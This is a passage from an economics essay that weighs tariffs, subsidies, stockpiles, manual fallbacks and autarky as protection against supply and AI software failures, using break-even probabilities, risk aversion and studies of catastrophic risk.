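Governments can also buy too much protection, or the wrong kind, because any industry that wants less foreign competition can claim to be vital. In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium in the name of national security. The tariffs soon applied to Canada and the European Union, including many of America's military allies, although the defence secretary had written that the military needed only about 3 percent of American production of each metal. Canada and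 the EU retaliated with tariffs on American goods, including whiskey. Retaliation raises the cost of protection, and much of that increase falls on exporters who had no part in the decision.

Subsidies can outlast their purpose. The US Congress began subsidising wool and mohair in 1954, partly to secure material for military uniforms. The military took wool off its list of strategic materials a few years later, but Congress didn't vote to end the payments until 1993. The farmers who received the payments had a strong reason to defend them, and the cost to each taxpayer was too small to notice.

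Protecting domestic producers can even reduce supply security. Industrial policy that limits competition or the spread of technology is likely to create weaknesses, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *When does industrial policy reduce supply chain risk?* (2024). America's barriers to imported infant formula created such a weakness in 2022.

The foreign risk is easy to overestimate or underestimate. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) finds that American industry depends on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, much more than ordinary trade figures indicate, but that more than 80 percent of its inputs still come from within the country. These findings support looking for particular dangerous gaps rather than protecting everything.

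### Taxes, standards, stock obligations or subsidies?

| Remedy | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Harm that a government can measure | Hard to set the rate |
| Standard | Parts and software that firms need to replace quickly | Can hold back better designs |
| Stock obligation | Essential goods that keep well | Useless if the goods can't move |
| Subsidy | Plants or research that no firm would pay for | Hard to end |

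A tax works best when each firm's choice adds a known amount of risk for others. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier recall a 1976 argument by Bhagwati and Srinivasan that a tariff makes sense if importing more makes an embargo more likely, because no single importer takes that into account. A software fault doesn't become more likely because a country imports more wheat, so the argument gives little support to tariffs as protection against AI failure. A tax on using the most popular AI provider would target the problem more directly. But nobody knows the right rate, and the tax could push firms towards another provider whose model makes the same mistakes.

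If all ordering systems used a standard format for orders and stock records, a warehouse could move to another provider or print the records and work by hand. Warehouses should still use different software, since running the same program in all of them would bring back the shared weakness.

Requiring firms to hold stock avoids the problem of expected price caps and rescues, because each firm must hold the goods whether or not it expects to profit from them. Its competitors bear the same cost, and inspectors can check compliance by counting the stock. The rule should let firms use the stock in a real shortage, or the goods will go unused when people need them.

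A rule can't create some kinds of protection, such as a factory for something the country doesn't make, so these need subsidies. Motta and Polo (2024), in *Supply chain disruption and precautionary industrial policy*, find that firms invest too little in improving an inferior domestic technology when foreign supply might fail, which supports subsidies for research. Production subsidies can serve the same purpose if making more now lowers costs later. To reduce the risk of another wool subsidy, a government could pay for a specified capacity, let firms bid for the contract and set an end date.

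The warehouse in the earlier example does not need any of this money. Its manual fallback costs about 21p per customer a year, so a government could require the fallback and send an inspector to watch the drill.

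## How likely and how severe must a failure be to justify the cost?

A premium of 21p per customer needs very little justification, while giving up 5 percent of income every year needs a great deal. By the simple rule, a measure is worth the chance of a failure × the loss × the share of the loss prevented. Take a 1 percent yearly chance of a failure that cuts consumption by 30 percent for a year, and a measure that prevents half of the loss:

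*0.01 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or 0.15 percent of consumption a year*

For an average American, who consumed about $56,000 worth of goods and services in 2023, that is $84 a year. The same rule gives the break-even probability, the yearly chance of failure at which a measure is just worth its premium. With a premium of 5 percent, the break-even probability is 0.05 ÷ (0.30 × 0.5), or one in three.

### Adding risk aversion

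The simple rule counts every lost dollar equally, but people cut holidays before they cut meals, so the last dollars lost hurt much more than the first. Economists usually describe this with the utility function

*u(c) = c^(1 − g) ÷ (1 − g)*

where *c* is consumption as a fraction of normal and *g* is risk aversion. Studies in finance and macroeconomics put *g* between 2 and 5, according to Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*. With *g* = 3, an extra dollar is worth nearly three times as much to someone living on 70 percent of normal consumption as it is in a normal year. To someone living on 10 percent, it is worth a thousand times as much.

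With *g* = 3, the function becomes −1/(2c²), so people are best off when the average of 1/c² is lowest. That makes 1/c² a kind of hardship score, equal to 1 in a normal year. The example then works out like this:

1. Without the measure, a failure leaves people with 0.7 of normal consumption, for a score of 1/0.7² = 2.041. With a 1 percent chance of failure, the average score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.041 = 1.0104.
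2. With the measure, a failure leaves them with 0.85, for a score of 1.384. The average is 1.0038 before they pay for the measure.
3. A premium *m* reduces consumption to (1 − m) of what it would have been, in good years and bad, and so divides every score by (1 − m)².
4. The measure breaks even when 1.0038 ÷ (1 − m)² = 1.0104, which gives *m* = 0.33 percent.

So risk aversion slightly more than doubles what the measure is worth, from 0.15 to 0.33 percent of consumption. For a given premium, the same steps give

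*break-even probability = (k − 1) ÷ [(A − 1) − k × (B − 1)]*

where *k* is 1/(1 − m)² and *A* and *B* are the hardship scores in a failure without and with the measure. For a 5 percent premium, *k* is 1.108 and the break-even probability is 17.6 percent, or about once every six years. If the failure destroys 90 percent of consumption instead of 30, it falls to 0.11 percent, or about once in 900 years.

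The table shows how much of this comes from the choice of *g* when the premium is 5 percent, the failure lasts a year, and the measure prevents half of the loss.

| Risk aversion | Break-even probability, 30% loss | Break-even probability, 90% loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple rule) | 33% | 11% |
| 1 | 26% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 22% | 0.65% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.017% |

Economists who disagree about risk aversion will still reach roughly similar answers for a 30 percent loss. But if the loss is 90 percent, raising the coefficient of risk aversion from 2 to 4 changes the answer almost fortyfold, and nobody has good evidence about how people value money when they have lost nearly everything.

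The method also treats a country as one household, which makes protection look less valuable than it is. If the 30 percent loss falls entirely on half of the population, who each lose 60 percent, the measure in the example is worth about 1 percent of consumption instead of 0.33. (This assumes that nobody knows beforehand which half they will be in.)

To justify the same premium, a three-month failure must be four times as likely each year as a one-year failure with the same percentage loss, and a three-year failure must be about a third as likely. The next table applies this to two premiums, again assuming that half of the loss is prevented and that risk aversion is 3.

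| Failure | Break-even probability, premium 0.05% | Break-even probability, premium 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% loss for a year | 3.1% | Never worthwhile |
| 30% loss for three months | 0.6% | 26% |
| 30% loss for a year | 0.15% | 6.4% |
| 90% loss for three months | 0.004% | 0.17% |
| 90% loss for a year | 0.001% | 0.04% |

The loss in the first row is roughly the size of Germany's in the 2022 energy crisis. Even if a loss that size happened every year, a country that paid 2 percent of its consumption to prevent half of it would spend more than it saved.

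### Ranking the measures

The ranking table uses the one-year, 30 percent failure. The autarky premiums are the low and high ends of the usual estimates for the United States, and the figure for general relocalisation is the OECD's estimate of the loss in world GDP. The stockpile is the 90-day reserve of oil and wheat, which costs $21.60 per person a year. The chip premium comes from the earlier example.

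Nobody has priced fallback operation for a whole economy. The warehouse example used an invented cost of 21p per customer, and water, power, payments, hospitals and transport would need similar fallbacks. For the whole economy, the table assumes a hundred times the warehouse cost, or about $27 per person.

| Measure | Premium | Half of loss prevented | A tenth prevented | A hundredth prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
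| Oil and wheat stocks | 0.04% (partly assumed) | 0.12% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Fallback operation | 0.05% (assumed) | 0.15% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| Half of chips made at home | 0.1% (assumed) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 13% |
| Autarky, low estimate | 2% | 6.4% | 32% | Never |
| General relocalisation | 5.5% | 20% | Never | Never |
| Autarky, high estimate | 8% | 31% | Never | Never |

The last three columns give the lowest yearly chance of failure that would justify each measure's cost, and "never" means the measure would not be worthwhile even if the failure came every year. The share of the loss that each measure prevents is an assumption, but the measures differ so much in cost that their ranking hardly depends on these shares. Even if stocks or fallback operation prevented only a hundredth of the loss, either would be worthwhile at a slightly lower chance of failure than the cheapest autarky that prevented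 half.

Which column applies depends on the failure. In a long software outage, fallback operation might come close to the first column, since the warehouse could still move 40 percent of its usual cases without its software. A tenth may be too high for the oil and wheat stocks, which cover only part of what people need. Domestically made chips probably belong in the last column or beyond it, because existing machines keep running for years without new chips. Autarky belongs in the first column only if trade stops while domestic systems keep working, and such a stoppage would still have to happen at least once every 16 years to justify the cost.

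The measures also overlap, so a country that buys the cheaper ones first has less reason to buy autarky. Suppose stocks and fallback operation have halved the loss, to 15 percent. If autarky prevents half of what remains, a failure would have to occur about once every five years, instead of once every 16, to justify autarky's cost at the low estimate.

When a measure protects against several kinds of failure, their chances add up. Fallback operation breaks even if the chance of a failure it protects against is 0.15 percent a year. Five unrelated causes, such as a cloud failure or an attack on the ordering systems, would be enough even if each occurred only once in 3,000 years. This favours fallback operation and stocks over a chip plant, which helps mainly when chips run short.

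### What rare disasters have cost

A 30 percent fall in consumption would be far worse than anything most rich countries have experienced since the 1940s, but it is close to the average for the disasters economists study. Robert Barro compiled a list of twentieth-century falls in GDP per person of at least 15 percent, mostly during wars and depressions. They occurred in a typical country in about 1.7 percent of years and averaged 29 percent. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2009), Barro estimated that people would give up around 20 percent of GDP every year to eliminate such disasters, compared with about 1.5 percent for ordinary booms and recessions.

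That seems to support even very expensive protection, but in Barro's model, disasters lower consumption permanently. If each disaster were of average size and lasted only one year, preventing them all would be worth about 0.8 percent a year by the hardship method above. Real disasters fall between these two cases. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, which uses more than a century of consumption data from 24 countries, found that countries later recover about half of the drop. An AI failure that leaves factories and people unharmed should be easier to recover from than a war, so the one-year figure is probably the better guide unless the failure damages the power grid or leads to a war.

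The 20 percent is also the value of eliminating all disasters. No amount of local production would have prevented the Second World War, and a measure that only partly addresses one cause of disaster does not justify paying the full 20 percent.

### Can the worst case settle the question by itself?

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that for some risks the extreme cases may outweigh everything else. This depends on whether probability falls faster than harm rises. With risk aversion of 3, the hardship score quadruples each time people's remaining consumption is halved. If each halving is only an eighth as likely as the one before, it adds half as much to the average score, and the total levels off. If each is half as likely as the one before, it adds twice as much, so the total grows without limit and people would pay almost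 anything for protection.

Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme events falls more slowly than exponentially. Both versions of this example have fat tails, but only the second gives an infinite answer. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, also uses a similar model to argue that the answer is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

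Weitzman argues that experience cannot show which kind of tail we face, because it does not include the events that matter. The paper's climate example gives a 5 percent chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman calls these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Estimates for a worldwide AI failure would be even cruder, since climate scientists at least had 22 published studies to average. To avoid an infinite answer, Weitzman puts a finite but very large value on preventing the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on saving a life. The result then depends heavily on that value, which nobody can measure.

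One of Nordhaus's objections to Weitzman's result is that the utility function behind it gives absurd advice near zero consumption. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, a society that followed this advice would pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion, or far smaller. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them is ruinously expensive. Nordhaus also examined two databases of past falls in consumption and concluded that their tails were not fat enough to produce Weitzman's result. This is weaker evidence against fat tails for a technology with no such record.

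The most important objection to Weitzman's theorem for self-sufficiency is that it doesn't consider whether any policy can change the outcome. A terrible outcome is a reason to spend money only if the spending changes it. If no available policy can stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defense. Local farms and workshops cannot prevent human extinction, so extinction cannot justify their premium, however much weight we give it. Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details, and his basic idea that it is unsafe to ignore the tail just because there is no data on it still holds.

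Nordhaus suggests a practical way to find out whether a policy depends on very rare, extreme events. A city that writes building rules for earthquakes can first plan for the worst in 100 years, then for the worst in 1,000 years, and so on. If the rules stop changing, the rarer earthquakes don't affect the policy. If the required distance from the fault keeps growing, the policy depends on how rare an earthquake the city chooses to plan for.

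Among the measures in the ranking table, stocks and fallback operation may already be worthwhile against a 30 percent loss once in several hundred years, and the possibility of worse failures strengthens the case for them. The case for autarky depends almost entirely on rare, extreme failures. If autarky costs 2 percent and prevents half of the loss, a 90 percent loss once in 2,300 years would justify it. But no evidence can show whether such a failure comes once in 2,000 years or once in 200,000.

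Autarky can also carry a similarly small risk of causing a catastrophe, and that risk is just as hard to measure. A closed economy that suffers two terrible harvests, or a plant disease, has nobody to buy food from. If autarky caused catastrophes as often as it prevented ones of the same size, it would be worth nothing. It seems unwise to give up several percent of income on a guess that autarky would prevent a catastrophe while ignoring the chance that it would cause one. This objection is weaker for cheap measures because a country loses so little if the guess is wrong.

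### Other catastrophes compete for the same money

A country that pays for protection against AI failures also has to consider pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck show that judging each risk separately can lead to overspending, even when each judgement is correct on its own.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. With risk aversion of 2, people would give up 40 percent of their consumption, now and at that date, to avert one of them. They would give up 60 percent to avert both, not 80, because further sacrifices hurt more once people have given up 40 percent. If averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, but people are best off averting only one.

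Starting with the most serious catastrophe can also be a mistake. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, people would give up 50 percent of consumption to avert one catastrophe, and averting it costs 33 percent. They would give up 37.5 percent to avert either of two others, which cost 20 percent each to avert. Society should avert the first if it can avert only one, but if it can avert any number of them, it should avert only the other two.

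The ordinary test works well for small premiums, but these are enormous. A government can judge a stockpile that costs 0.04 percent of consumption without first deciding how to handle other threats, such as nuclear terrorism. Autarky at 8 percent has to be weighed against those threats, because it would leave people less able to afford protection from them. Many modest programmes can together have the same effect. If a country faces many separate threats, each worth 2 percent to avert and costing 1.5 percent, it should stop after averting 17 of them with risk aversion of 2, and after nine with risk aversion of 3.

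The other risks compete for money, but with risk aversion above 1, they also make each separate protection more valuable, because a person already exposed to pandemics and wars has more to fear from a further loss. Reducing a risk can be worthwhile even if a country can't remove it completely. In the same model, people would pay more than half as much to halve the chance of a catastrophe as to eliminate it.

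### When nobody knows the odds

All of these calculations need a probability. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when people know the odds and "ambiguity" when they don't, and most people dislike ambiguity more. In one model of this dislike, a decision-maker considers a range of probabilities and acts as if the worst one were true.

Suppose officials think the yearly chance of a failure that causes a 30 percent loss for one year is between 0.1 and 5 percent. A measure that prevents half of that loss is worth 0.03 percent of consumption at the low end and 1.6 percent at the high end. Cautious officials would use the higher figure and buy stocks and fallback operation. Autarky would still be too expensive even if it prevented half of the loss, because the low estimate of its cost is 2 percent.

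Kancs (2024), in *Uncertainty of Supply Chains*, applies this idea to firms choosing where to buy their inputs. Firms that look only at cost may all choose suppliers in the same place, and a shock there can stop the entire chain. Making each firm more cautious does not reliably solve this, since each still ignores the others' losses. A planner who spreads suppliers across places can ensure that some survive a shock to any one place, but the chain is less efficient in normal times. To protect against AI failures, the planner would also have to choose suppliers that use different software.

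Caution about unknown odds does not always favour protection, because officials are also unsure how much of the loss a measure would prevent. If it could prevent anywhere from none to half of the loss, officials who act on the worst case must assume it prevents none, and should not buy it. This is a problem for local production that depends on outside systems, but less of one for a warehouse that shipped goods by hand in a drill last month. Running the drill also costs far less than finding out the true probability of a worldwide failure.

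The worst-case rule is weak because someone has to choose where the range ends. Without data, a steelmaker who wants tariffs can always propose a higher number. Publishing the range and the decision that follows from each end would at least let others see how much the decision depends on where the range ends.

### Planning a network that can fail

Radke, Verpoort and colleagues (2025) made such a calculation for Europe's future supply of hydrogen, which the EU hopes will replace natural gas. In *Planning resilient hydrogen supply chains under disruption risk*, they modelled imports in 2050 through four pipelines, two from the north-west and two from North Africa. Ships can also bring hydrogen as ammonia, at a higher price.

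One study compares three scenarios: pipelines never fail, they fail but planners build the network as if they never would, and they fail but planners know the odds and build accordingly. Compared with the first scenario, Europe is 16 percent worse off if planners ignore the risk of failure, but only 4 percent worse off if they plan for it. Planning for failures is worth about €24 billion. Planners nearly double the network's capacity by building import terminals for ships and extra pipelines within Europe, which raises infrastructure spending from €1.75 billion to €4.31 billion.

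Buying from more places recovers 11 percentage points of the loss by itself. Building more capacity on the cheapest routes recovers 4, and doing both recovers 12. Planning also makes outcomes steadier, reducing the standard deviation of Europe's gains from €63 billion to €8 billion.

The model contains a break-even probability like the ones in the ranking table. In a simplified version with one risky pipeline and one reliable sea route,

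*break-even probability = fixed cost of shipping capacity ÷ net value of the first hydrogen it delivers in an outage*

Radke and colleagues estimate that a terminal can be worth building even if it is needed in only about 2 percent of years, or one year in 50.

But the large gain depends on the assumption that pipelines fail very often. The yearly chance of an outage is 8 percent for each of the two north-western pipelines and 37 and 41 percent for the two from North Africa, so all four work in fewer than a third of years. The researchers derived these odds from the higher interest rates that investors charge in riskier countries, which are a very rough guide to whether a pipeline will work. In the simplified model, the gain from planning, as a share of the total benefit, roughly equals the chance of an outage. If that chance were 1 percent a year, the gain would be at most about 1 percent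 of the value of the hydrogen, and planners would not build the terminal.

The model also assumes that pipelines fail independently and that ships never fail. If every pipeline and port used the same faulty control system, both assumptions would be wrong and the terminal would be worth much less. But the model leaves out risk aversion, which would strengthen the case for backup capacity. The study is good evidence that ignoring known risks is expensive. It doesn't show that European production is the solution, since its planners add foreign routes and produce no hydrogen in Europe.

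### Preparing to lose industry

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) studied a much worse failure in *Long term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry compared to artificial general intelligence safety*. A solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyber-attack could cut off electricity and stop most industry over a large part of the world. The measures they consider are mainly plans and research into how people could farm, move goods and communicate without industry, and they do not propose that anyone give up industry beforehand.

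The researchers compared the value of spending $30 million, less than half a cent for each person alive, on preparing for the loss of industry with the value of spending more on making advanced AI safe. One model drew partly on a poll of people at conferences for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. It gave about 88 percent confidence that the thirty-millionth dollar was better spent on preparing for the loss of industry. A second model, which used one of the researchers' own estimates, gave about 50 percent. For the first dollars spent, both models gave around 99 percent.

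These percentages mostly reflect the beliefs of a small group, and they include effects on the far future that the other comparisons here leave out. The low price is a more persuasive argument than the confidence figures, because a plan for harnessing cattle and making hand tools costs almost nothing compared with losing a third to a half of the world's harvests. The plan could be worthwhile even if the odds of such a loss were far too small to estimate.

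### Counting lives as well as income

Lost consumption is a poor measure of a failure that kills people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when deciding on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. As a rough check on this figure, Jones points to the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when faced with a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

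Jones's main model assumes a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone at the end of the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, even without counting future generations. Across ten million runs with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

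The zeros come from cases where the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Jones's test is roughly whether

*effectiveness of spending × years of spending × value of the risk that can be removed*

is greater than 1. In the main case, it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and even the first dollar would not be worth spending. So a very valuable goal can still justify no spending on a method that hardly works, for the same reason that the share of the loss prevented matters so much in the ranking table.

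The planner in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid extinction through AI, even if the risk were about 1 percent. This figure and Jones's 15.8 percent both concern extinction, so neither is a budget for local production.

Jones's method also applies to failures that most people survive. Suppose a long failure of food, water and medicine supplies kills one person in a thousand. At $10 million per life, the deaths amount to a loss of $10,000 for each member of the population, on top of any lost consumption. If such a failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, preventing half of the deaths is worth $50 per person a year. Stocks and fallback operation together cost about $49 per person a year in the ranking table, so preventing half of the deaths would justify their cost even if they prevented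 no other loss. Autarky would cost an American more than $1,100 a year at the low estimate.
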